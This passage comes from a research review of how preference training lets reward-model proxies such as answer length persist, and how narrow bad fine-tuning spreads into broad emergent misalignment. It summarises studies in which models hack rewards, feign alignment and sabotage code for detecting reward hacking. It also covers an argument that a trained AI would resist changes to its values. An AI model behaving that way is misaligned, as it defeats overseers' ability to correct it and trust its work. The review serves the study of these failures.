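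*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) explains the eventual choice by treating learning as compression. The learner favours the rule with the shortest total description, which is the length of the rule plus the length needed to encode the labels using it. Labels that the rule predicts badly take more units to encode. Suppose that "prefer the correct" takes 500 more units to describe than "prefer the longer". In the original dataset it saves 0.573 − 0.325 = 0.248 units per pair, so its total becomes shorter after about 2,000 pairs. If there are no conflict pairs, the two rules predict the labels equally well, and the extra 500 units are never recovered. The paper also identifies cases where more data does harm, because it makes a complicated but unreliable cue worth learning.

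These studies used supervised learning, mostly on images or artificial data. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) notes that language models can often predict the next words from a stylistic cue or a familiar phrase. The loss drops as soon as a model learns such a cue, even if it has learned nothing about the reasoning behind the text.

There is also some evidence from preference training. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) reports that Moya and colleagues, studying DPO, traced a policy's reliance on a proxy to two properties of the preference pairs: how much more of the proxy the preferred responses contain on average, and how closely the proxy correlates with the intended feature. Both are at their maximum in the set of 1,000 pairs that contains no conflict pairs. This result implies that persistence comes mainly from the data, which developers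 can change.

### Optimising against a proxy

In RLHF, the reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains, so any proxy it has learned persists at least until the developers retrain it. In the meantime, the policy can learn to exploit that proxy.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the process with three possible responses to a prompt. A good response has a quality of 0.9 and a mediocre one has a quality of 0.6, and the policy initially gives each a probability of 49%. A third response has a quality of only 0.4 and a probability of 2%. The reward is 60% quality and 40% a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the rare response and 0 for the other two, their rewards are 0.54 for the good response, 0.36 for the mediocre one and 0.64 for the rare one. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then gives these results:

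| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Good response | Mediocre response | Rare response | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The reward model ranks the two common responses correctly, so mild optimisation, limited by a penalty, improves quality. As the penalty weakens, the policy moves to the rare response, where the reward model is wrong. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues more generally that if a reward model is inaccurate among the responses it scores highest, the policy may do well while it stays near its starting point, but its win rate collapses as it moves away.

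The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022 has the same shape. In their reinforcement learning runs, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, with the same $d$ as in their sampling formula but separately fitted constants, and it peaked at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Random error in the reward model could not produce the fall by itself. If the reward model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would still rise in fixed proportion to the reward model's score. It would rise half as much if the gold score and the noise had equal variance. So the policies must have reached responses on which the reward model was systematically wrong.

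Gao and colleagues found that training a reward model on its data four times instead of once did not change the gold score after optimisation, whereas four times as much new data improved it substantially. But the returns on new data are small. Aouad and colleagues tested their formula by training reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a larger model. The best gold score that selection could reach grew roughly as the formula predicts, and a 500-fold increase in data raises the formula's $\sqrt{\log M}$ term by only 40%.

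More recent results suggest that the fall is avoidable but the gap between score and quality is not. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies against reward models from the same two families, with a KL penalty. They used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. At the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in the reward model's score was not matched by a gain in the gold score. The gold score levelled off and never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. In one run the unmatched share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, so most of the later gain was unmatched. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had left out of most of their runs.

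Their policies also learned different habits from different reward models. Neither reward model could check facts, but the Qwen one gave higher scores to confident details. Policies trained on it invented details about nonexistent studies, companies and other items in 97% to 100% of tests, compared with 83% and 95% before reinforcement learning. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to displays of diligence. Policies trained on it left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. The policies' tendency to adopt a wrong answer suggested by the user hardly changed, and the reward models neither penalised nor rewarded it. A bad habit can therefore persist simply because the reward model does not penalise it, and it can grow if rewarded.

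*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a KL penalty as a way to limit the damage from a faulty reward model by restricting how far the policy can move. The penalty doesn't correct the reward model, so the policy still optimises the same faulty score within that limit.

### Values that preserve themselves

Early proxies could also persist in reinforcement learning because an agent's behaviour affects what it is later trained on. *Shard Theory*, an overview of a research programme on how agents acquire values, starts from the idea that a reward strengthens whatever computations were active shortly before it. A "shard" is a strengthened computation that influences behaviour in certain situations. For example, a baby who gets a lollipop may develop a shard that makes it reach for bright red discs.

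As agents become more capable, their shards can affect which experiences they have. The overview gives the example of someone who dislikes their own egotism and turns down a prestigious law school because studying there would make it worse. An agent's present values would similarly lead it to avoid rewards that would strengthen competing values. The overview says the theory will probably not work out, although it is specific enough to test.

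Alex Turner uses these ideas in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* to argue that persistence could be useful. He imagines developers who want an AI to value diamonds, a simpler target than human values. They start with a pretrained model that already has a concept of diamonds, reward it for approaching a diamond, and penalise it for approaching other objects put in the diamond's place. These conflict cases are meant to stop the model from learning a proxy such as "go to shiny objects", and the developers use them before the model understands training well enough to manipulate it.

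The developers then set harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, always with a diamond at the end. The model's interest in diamonds contributes to every reward, so training keeps strengthening it. Turner cites gradient starvation here. Because the diamond concept already earns the reward, other concepts that might have replaced it get little gradient. Eventually the model understands its own training and avoids changes that would make it care less about diamonds. Turner presents this as a plausible story with invented details. He leaves open how to ensure the right concept forms first and how it would survive once the model starts to reflect on its values.

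Critics doubt that an early interest in diamonds would keep controlling the model's behaviour. Simple diamond-seeking tasks would not make the model intelligent, and harder tasks would also reward other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even the diamond training could produce several related goals, such as seeking glittering objects or cut stones, or being near diamonds. When the model later resolved conflicts between these goals, the strongest one would not necessarily win. People who enjoy mocking their opponents but feel slightly uneasy about it, for instance, may decide on reflection that the unease is right.

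The critics agree that early proxies can last, but they expect many to last together. Turner's argument depends on the intended value forming early and dominating the others. If "go to shiny objects" formed first, the same process of self-preservation would protect that value instead.

According to a related argument, training favours simple solutions, which helps capability more than alignment. General reasoning ability reduces the loss on almost any task, even a badly designed one. A capable model can also correct its own mistakes. If it has learned that answers involving logarithms usually begin with 2, its calculations will fail when it uses this rule to model a bridge, and it can then trace the error and fix it.

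The world does not correct values in this way. Suppose judges sometimes reward flattery, and a model comes to value both helping people and making them dependent on it. No fact of physics or mathematics will show that the second value is a mistake. The model might notice it and disapprove, but it would be judging by the values it already has. Only the trainers can provide an outside standard, and their ratings contain the same bias that caused the problem.

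This argument is strongest where ratings are biased or where training has ended. It gives less reason to expect persistence while trainers keep supplying accurately labelled conflict cases, because those labels provide an outside standard. It also assumes that a model will not simply want to have the values its trainers intended, the point disputed in the previous section. So far, the evidence for self-preserving values consists of thought experiments and comparisons with people.

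### Fixed pairs and training loops

Gradient starvation needs only a dataset and a suitable loss, so it can affect a reward model trained once on fixed pairs or a policy trained by DPO.

Over-optimisation also requires a process that selects responses by their scores, such as training a policy or choosing the highest-scoring of many samples. It can occur even when the policy generates no new training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods follow the same curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more heavily on length.

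A model's values can preserve themselves only if its behaviour affects its later training. This mechanism does not apply to a reward model, because it does not choose the next preference pair. But an RLHF policy, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, learns from responses it has just produced, so a habit can persist even if the policy has no understanding of its training. Suppose a policy writes a short answer only 1% of the time, and each update compares eight of its responses to a prompt. All eight will be long in 92% of cases, and the policy will then learn nothing about whether a short answer would have scored better.

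A reward model can also become part of a loop if developers collect new preference pairs from the policy's responses. If the policy almost always writes long answers, few of these will pair a short correct answer with a long incorrect one, and the reward model would need such pairs to stop favouring length. OpenAI suspected a similar loop through reused model outputs in the goblin case.

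## The view that longer training leads to broader rules

On the third view, a model can end training with a broad rule. A language model learns to represent many general traits during pretraining, including malice, because people with those traits appear in its training text. Fine-tuning on one kind of bad behaviour may strengthen the general trait, which then affects unrelated behaviour. The main evidence is emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example.

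### Why the broader rule can be cheaper

Suppose developers fine-tune a model only on examples of insecure code. The rules "write insecure code" and "cause harm" fit these examples equally well. The narrow rule needs an extra condition limiting it to code, but none of the examples show that the model should behave differently on other tasks.

A small invented model shows how the broad rule can grow. The log-odds of a bad response start at −5 for every prompt, a probability of 0.7%. Training can raise them by $a$ on all prompts and by a further $n$ on coding prompts only. Every training example is a coding prompt with a bad response, so both adjustments receive the same gradient:

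$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{dn}{dt} = 1-\sigma(-5+a+n)$$

| Time | Bad responses on coding prompts | Bad responses on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 50% | 8% |
| 14 | 95% | 27% |
| 79 | 99.3% | 50% |
| 554 | 99.9% | 73% |

The model has almost mastered the coding examples by time 14, but most of the broadening comes later. A developer who tracked only the coding prompts would see almost no change after time 14.

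The general trait might also be easier to strengthen than a new code-specific rule. If the trait's feature is three times as large, as the length feature was in the 1,000 pairs, $a$ grows nine times as fast as $n$. The model then gives bad responses to 90% of other prompts by the time it gives them to 95% of coding prompts. A change that kept the behaviour within code would have a sum of squared weight changes ten times that of the smallest change that fits the coding examples equally well.

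There is some evidence that the general solution is also easier to reach than the narrow one in real models. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who found this using measures of efficiency and stability.

The result changes if the training data include counterexamples to the broader rule. If half of the examples are non-coding prompts with good responses, and both features are the same size, bad responses to non-coding prompts peak at about 13% and then fall towards zero. The argument for ever-broader rules is therefore strongest when the data contain no such counterexamples.

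### From insecure code to general misbehaviour

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, discovered the effect through supervised fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security vulnerability. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. Some recommended violence as a way to make money quickly or called for the end of humanity.

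Their controls help identify the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The educational examples contained the same kind of vulnerable code, so learning to write it was not enough. The context also had to suggest that the assistant was acting badly. Inoculation prompting, a corrective method covered later, also works by changing that context.

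In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the result to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. For example, after training on incorrect car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

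Mixing correct and incorrect examples did not reliably confine the behaviour. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice examples were subtly incorrect, while for code three quarters of the examples had to be incorrect. The correct examples came from the same field as the incorrect ones, so they did not teach the model to behave well outside it.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning. They trained OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, using another model to score its responses and reward inaccurate ones. Misalignment increased as training went on. o3-mini received only a number for each of its own answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning shows a model complete bad answers, which may contain other signs of bad character. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents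 it.

### A persona inside the model

To look for that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. They compared 2.1 million features in GPT-4o before and after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples and selected the 1,000 whose activity increased most. They then tested these by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's internal activity, or subtracting it, to see how the model's behaviour changes.

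Ten features affected misalignment especially strongly. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. After reinforcement learning, some o3-mini models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

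Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning strengthens a bad one because it lowers the loss by making the bad training answers more probable. The same character also produces other bad behaviour, so the misbehaviour spreads. This mechanism gives the invented adjustment $a$ a possible physical counterpart. Steering shows that the features can cause misalignment, but not that fine-tuning chose them because they were the easiest way to lower the loss.

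The toxic-persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. A general trait can therefore strengthen before it has a visible effect. However, this result compares models trained on different mixtures, not earlier and later checkpoints of one model.

Erosion of safety training is another possible explanation for broad misalignment, but it cannot be the whole cause. When Wang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o on bad advice, a version that had never received safety training became about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version. Loss of good behaviour may still contribute. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features whose activity fell during fine-tuning, and strengthening some of them realigned the models. However, many of these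 features had only a limited ability to make the original model misaligned when suppressed.

A little training can weaken a general trait as well as strengthen it, so if the broad state is an end point, a model can easily leave it. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%.

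### Exploiting reward models and training tasks

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) is closer to preference training because its model learned to exploit biases in reward models. The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents describing such biases, including a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to exploit some of the biases. Afterwards, the model also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents.

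The rule "do whatever reward models favour" covers all these cases better than a list of separate habits. A policy could therefore learn to exploit a reward model's proxies in general, including ones it was never trained to exploit. But the documents had given the model both the list of biases and the idea that connects them. The result shows that a model can use a unifying concept when it has one, but leaves open whether ordinary preference training leads a model to form one.

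Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) used a more realistic training process. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring instead of completing the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training process where such cheating was possible.

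When the model learned to cheat, other kinds of misbehaviour increased sharply, though none of them was needed to earn the coding reward. The model cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied RLHF safety training with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well on similar chat questions but remained misaligned on agentic tasks. Preference training had therefore made the broad misbehaviour depend on whether the task was chat or agentic work, instead of removing it.

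Reward hacking does not always spread this far. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, deception and sabotage of oversight increased, but its score on their main misalignment test stayed at zero, even though the toxic-persona feature became more active. The results may differ partly because Anthropic's tests included agentic work, while OpenAI's main test consisted of 44 general questions.

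### Does a closer fit bring a broader rule?

If the broad rule is the easiest way to fit narrow data, models that fit the data better should usually be more broadly misaligned. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen and Phi models on insecure code, bad advice and chemistry answers. They used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed. In most cases, lower training loss went with more misalignment.

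They then looked for a training run that fitted the data well without becoming so broadly misaligned. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate. For each pair of runs, they checked whether the one with the lower loss also had the better alignment score, and recorded the largest difference in alignment score among the pairs where it did.

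The largest advantage was about 17 points out of 100 on 24 questions from the original emergent-misalignment research, but only about 2 points on 320 questions about harmful behaviour, so much of the 17-point advantage was probably due to the small number of questions. Changing the schedule did not produce a clearly better solution. This fits the idea that the narrow rule is hard to reach, but the test covered only one model and one dataset, and none of the schedules directly rewarded good behaviour outside finance.

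Zhang and colleagues also found that the model's state before fine-tuning partly determined where misalignment would appear. They used its internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning to predict the alignment score afterwards, and the predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation across questions. Fine-tuning also changed the activity on training and test questions in similar directions, especially when the original model's activity on the two kinds of question had already been similar.

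These results support the claim that broad rules build on existing representations. They also suggest that the trait spreads unevenly, because there would be no such variation to predict if it affected every question equally. Some of the effect may come from fine-tuning in general, since training on even the highest-rated human answers to chemistry questions caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the lowest-rated ones.

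### One trait or eight behaviours

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested more directly whether one broad trait describes the results. Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures hallucination, sycophancy, deception, discrimination, dangerous content, abusive content, hostility to human oversight, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They produced 104 models by training eight models separately on each of 13 datasets, using supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. They removed test questions on the same subject as the training data.

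For each behaviour, they calculated

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b' - r_b}{1-r_b}$$

where $r_b$ and $r_b'$ are the rates before and after fine-tuning. An increase from 40% to 70% therefore scores 0.5, because it covers half of the possible increase. The average across behaviours was 0.23 after training on bad examples and −0.02 after training on matched good ones. The bad content, not fine-tuning alone, must therefore have caused most of the change.

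The usual measure of emergent misalignment is the rate of bad answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on these questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Across the eight models, training on insecure code produced an average bad-answer rate of zero on the standard questions but increased discrimination by 0.18.

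In another calculation, one common component explained 77.5% of the variation in the scores. All eight behaviours increased with it, though deception and CBRN assistance followed it least closely. This does not show that fine-tuning strengthens one trait by the same amount across all behaviours, because Domingues and colleagues had first subtracted each dataset's average profile, which left largely variation between models. Models differed greatly in how easily they became misaligned, with average scores from 0.001 to 0.565, and such differences alone could produce a large common component.

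The results for individual models also look uneven. In Google's Gemma 4, deception rose by 0.43 while hallucination, discrimination and CBRN assistance barely changed. Even within sycophancy, models became more likely to echo a user's politics but no more likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged. Each fine-tuned model came from a single training run, so another run could change some of these differences.

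Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern across datasets. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned control over people or privacy violations, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. The toxic persona feature also increased recommendations of illegal acts, while a sarcasm feature increased factual errors. The persona explanation can account for these differences if fine-tuning strengthens a mixture of characters, but it then predicts the model's behaviour less precisely.

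Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found another limit to how broadly misalignment spreads. They used supervised fine-tuning to train models on bad advice, tutoring, criticism or summaries in medicine, finance or sport. Misalignment spread more easily to a new subject than to a new task. For example, a model trained to tutor badly in medicine was more likely to tutor badly in sport than to write bad criticism. Misalignment spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both can involve telling a person what to do.

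In a separate experiment with an artificial language, Askin and colleagues controlled how well a small model had learned each task before fine-tuning. Bad behaviour spread further across subjects when the model had learned the task well. They suggest that the model uses the same internal computation for a familiar task in every subject, so changing it in one subject changes it in others. The experiment had only six tasks, and the "bad" answers were arbitrary alternatives with no harmful meaning, but the result again links how far a behaviour spreads to what the model shared across cases before fine-tuning.

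"One broad trait" is too simple a description, because a rule can become much broader than its training examples without applying everywhere. Training on narrow bad data can affect many behaviours at once, but the effect depends on the original model, the data and the task.

### What checkpoints should show

To test whether longer training broadens a rule, researchers would need to measure the behaviour of several checkpoints of the same model, both on prompts like the training examples and on unrelated ones. If the rule is still broadening, bad behaviour on unrelated prompts should keep increasing after performance on the training examples has levelled off, as it does in the invented model. If an early habit merely persists, both rates should level off. If training refines the rule, bad behaviour on unrelated prompts should rise and then fall, provided the data contain counterexamples.

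The o3-mini experiments provide some support for the view that rules broaden with longer training, since misalignment increased during reinforcement learning. But later checkpoints also gave more incoherent answers, so Wang and colleagues reported results from the last checkpoint at which fewer than 5% of answers were incoherent. General damage to the model could explain part of the later increase in misalignment. In Anthropic's study, broad misbehaviour appeared when the model learned to cheat, which suggests that it learned the broad rule at the same time as the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues compared loss and misalignment using the final loss of separate runs, so their comparison does not show how one model changed over time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* provides evidence from checkpoints, which this report discusses with other studies of further training.

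Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning: the insecure-code study, the main persona experiments, the work on learning schedules, EMERGE, and Askin and colleagues' comparison of tasks and subjects. The o3-mini experiments and Anthropic's study used reinforcement learning. The training method can affect the result. Models without safety training became more misaligned than safety-trained ones under reinforcement learning, but the two differed little under supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own responses.

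Preference pairs would not necessarily prevent the broadening. A model can learn from a pair which response to prefer without learning which other prompts the rule should cover. If every pair in a dataset rewarded insecure code over secure code, the rules "write insecure code" and "cause harm" would both predict every label.

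## What reward models learn first, and whether labels or learner are at fault

Reward models allow a simpler test of the three views than policies do, because they don't influence their own training data. Most of the evidence concerns one proxy, length. It bears on the order in which reward models learn things, and on whether they learn a preference for longer answers from their judges or favour longer answers more than the judges did.

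### How much of the gain was length

Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained a reward model and then a policy for each of three datasets, starting from Llama models with 7 billion parameters. WebGPT has 19,600 human-labelled pairs of long answers to general questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from technical forums, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of assistant replies written by a language model, and the preferred reply is the one the model wrote when prompted to be helpful.

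Reinforcement learning made the answers longer in every case. To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word). Within each bucket $b$, they compared the average reward before and after training, then averaged the differences, weighting each by the number of answers $n_b$:

$$\text{gain at matched length} = \frac{\sum_b n_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big)}{\sum_b n_b}$$

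| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at matched length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

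On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from writing longer answers. The 2% figure is imprecise, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, the share was 15%. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already near the length limit before training.

The last row of the table comes from policies trained without a reward model. Their reward was $1 - |\text{length}/L - 1|$, which is highest when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens. With $L$ set to 156 for WebGPT, this reward worked nearly as well as the learned one.

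The judges in these comparisons were language models imitating human annotators, and they may have favoured length, but this could explain at most part of the result. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the original WebGPT model and kept the longest, it won only 48% of the time, even though these answers were longer than the length-trained policy's (141 tokens against 118). The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. The experiment therefore shows that the learned reward added little to a length target, but the answers may have improved in ways other than length.

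Singhal and colleagues also changed the reinforcement learning step, for example by penalising length or discarding long answers. These changes often shortened the answers, but never to their original length. They concluded that the reward models were the main cause of the added length. Across eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

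A reward model's scores can correlate highly with length even if the model gives length only a small weight. Longer answers won 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, so a model that considered only which answer was longer would fit those labels best with a score gap of just 0.23. Its scores could still follow length closely, because nothing else would affect them. Singhal and colleagues favour a similar explanation, in which length dominates because the reward models find few other clear patterns in most of the data.

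### What confidence over training shows

To see how the preference for length develops, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five epochs, or passes through the data. They measured the model's confidence on each training pair by averaging the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses over the last four epochs:

$$\bar c_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{e=2}^{5}\big[r_e(x_i,y_i^+) - r_e(x_i,y_i^-)\big]$$

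Here $r_e$ is the reward model after epoch $e$. A large positive value means the model consistently agreed with the label, and a large negative value means it consistently disagreed.

Most pairs had values near zero. Among the rest, the higher the confidence, the more often the preferred response was the longer one. When the model was confident but its ranking did not match the label, it had usually scored the longer response higher.

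This analysis identifies pairs that are easy for the model, but it reveals little about the order in which the model learns them. Suppose one pair has a gap of 2 in every epoch, while another has gaps of 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Singhal and colleagues left out the first epoch because it was noisy, so both pairs would have an average confidence of 2, although the model learned the first pair much earlier. The reward models they used for RLHF had trained for only one or two epochs, so much of the learning that matters probably took place in the epoch they left out.

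The pattern could even appear in a model that ignores length. In the example with 1,000 pairs, a model that uses only correctness agrees with 900 labels and chooses the longer answer in 720 of those pairs (80%). It disagrees with the other 100 labels and chooses the longer answer in 80 of those pairs. Its successes and errors both appear to follow length because correct answers are usually longer.

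### The order in which DPO learns behaviours

*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) provides more direct evidence about the order of learning. Im and Li used DPO to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to recognise statements that fit a given persona. For "agreeableness", the model had to answer Yes when asked if it would say that kindness is important, and No when asked if it would say that it enjoys arguments. Each persona, which they call a behaviour, had 500 statements that fit it and 500 that did not.

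They found that the model learns a behaviour faster when its internal representations of the two kinds of statement are further apart. The reason is easiest to see when only the final layer trains. Let $g(x)$ be the vector that the model computes for statement $x$ just before it answers, and let $u$ be the change that training has made to the difference between the final layer's weights for Yes and No. Set $s = 1$ if the right answer is Yes and $s = -1$ if it is No. The DPO loss becomes

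$$\mathcal{L}(u) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\, s\, u\cdot g(x)\big)\big]$$

where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. The gradient is $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma(-\beta s\,u\cdot g(x))\,s\,g(x)]$. At the start $u = 0$, so $\sigma$ equals ½ for every statement and they all have equal weight. The first step is therefore proportional to $\mathbb{E}[s\,g(x)]$, which is half the difference between the average vector for Yes statements and the average vector for No statements.

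Call this difference $b_i$ for behaviour $i$. If the training data contain $m$ behaviours in equal amounts, the first step moves $u$ in the direction of their average, $\bar b = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i b_i$. The average margin on behaviour $i$, meaning the quantity inside $\sigma$, then increases in proportion to $\bar b\cdot b_i$. Im and Li scale this product to define a priority level:

$$P_i = \frac{\bar b\cdot b_i}{\|\bar b\|\,\|b_*\|}$$

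where $b_*$ is the longest of the difference vectors.

For example, suppose $b_1$ has length 3, $b_2$ has length 1, and they are at right angles. Then $\bar b\cdot b_1 = 4.5$ and $\bar b\cdot b_2 = 0.5$, so the first step improves behaviour 1 nine times as much. The length feature had the same ninefold advantage in the 1,000 pairs, where it was three times as large as the correctness feature. If the angle between the two vectors is large enough (more than about 109° with these lengths), the first step makes the model worse at behaviour 2.

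Im and Li tested the formula by training a model on two behaviours at once. The behaviours in the first pair, pretending to want to help humans and seeking risk, differed a lot in priority, while those in the second, wanting to influence the world and subscribing to Islam, differed little. In both pairs the loss fell faster for the behaviour with higher priority, and the gap in speed was larger for the first pair. The results were the same when they trained all the model's parameters and when they repeated the test on another model, Mistral 7B.

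The formula is exact only for the first step. For later steps, Im and Li prove bounds for a single behaviour when only the final layer trains. One is an upper limit on how far the weights can move, which is higher for more distinguishable behaviours. Another is a minimum rate at which the model's boundary between Yes and No statements approaches a near-optimal one. This rate also rises with distinguishability, but the guarantee covers only a limited number of steps and requires the statements of each kind to vary little. The tasks were much simpler than judging full responses, because the model only had to answer Yes or No.

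These results support the idea that preference training teaches some behaviours before others, but the order depends on how well the model separates the examples, which isn't the same as how broad a rule is. Among five behaviours that Im and Li compared, subscribing to Buddhism was the easiest to distinguish and subscribing to average utilitarianism was the hardest, though neither is a broader version of the other. A coarse rule such as "longer is better" would be learned first only if the model's representations separated long responses from short ones more clearly than good responses from bad ones. The experiment does not show whether a model later drops a proxy, because the trainers wanted both behaviours in each pair.

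Another of their experiments suggests that preferences learned through DPO are easy to reverse. They trained a model with DPO, then reversed every label and continued training. The model learned the reversed labels faster than the original Llama 2 did, because the first round of DPO had moved the two kinds of statement further apart. On a general dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, about 100 steps of reversed training undid most of the original effect. This is evidence against the idea that early preferences are hard to change, but conflict pairs are a minority in ordinary data, so they would have a weaker effect than reversing every label.

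### Evidence that the labels are coarse

The labels are at fault if judges favour longer answers even when those answers are worse, and the learner is at fault if the model favours length more than the judges did. In the 1,000 pairs, the judges did not favour length itself, so any lasting preference for it would come from the learner.

The direction of the length preference seems to depend on the labels. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness labels, the correlation between reward and response length was about −0.3. A short refusal is often the most harmless answer, so the model learned to score shorter responses higher.

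In a more controlled comparison, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) labelled the same responses in two ways. One used GPT-4o's choice of the better response, and the other always preferred the larger model's response. After DPO, the policy trained on GPT-4o's choices wrote answers about 200 characters longer on average. The responses were the same, so the labels must have caused the difference.

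Evidence about human annotators is less clear. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) says the length bias after preference training probably comes from annotators who favour verbose responses. But the annotators in WebGPT chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, and some of those answers may have won because they contained more useful information. Researchers could test whether people reward length itself by showing them pairs of answers with the same content but different lengths.

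*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) separated length from other qualities, but it used language models as judges. It compared the win rates of Tülu 2 models before and after DPO, with and without controlling for the length of the answers they competed against. Controlling for length reduced the gain in win rate from 4.7 to 3.2 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 8.3 to 7.0 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. Length therefore explained about a third of the smaller model's gain and about a sixth of the larger model's.

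### What happened when the labels were balanced

If the labels cause the problem, removing their imbalance should solve it. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each size of length difference. They then trained new reward models and tested them on the original test sets:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
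| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation with length, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with length, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

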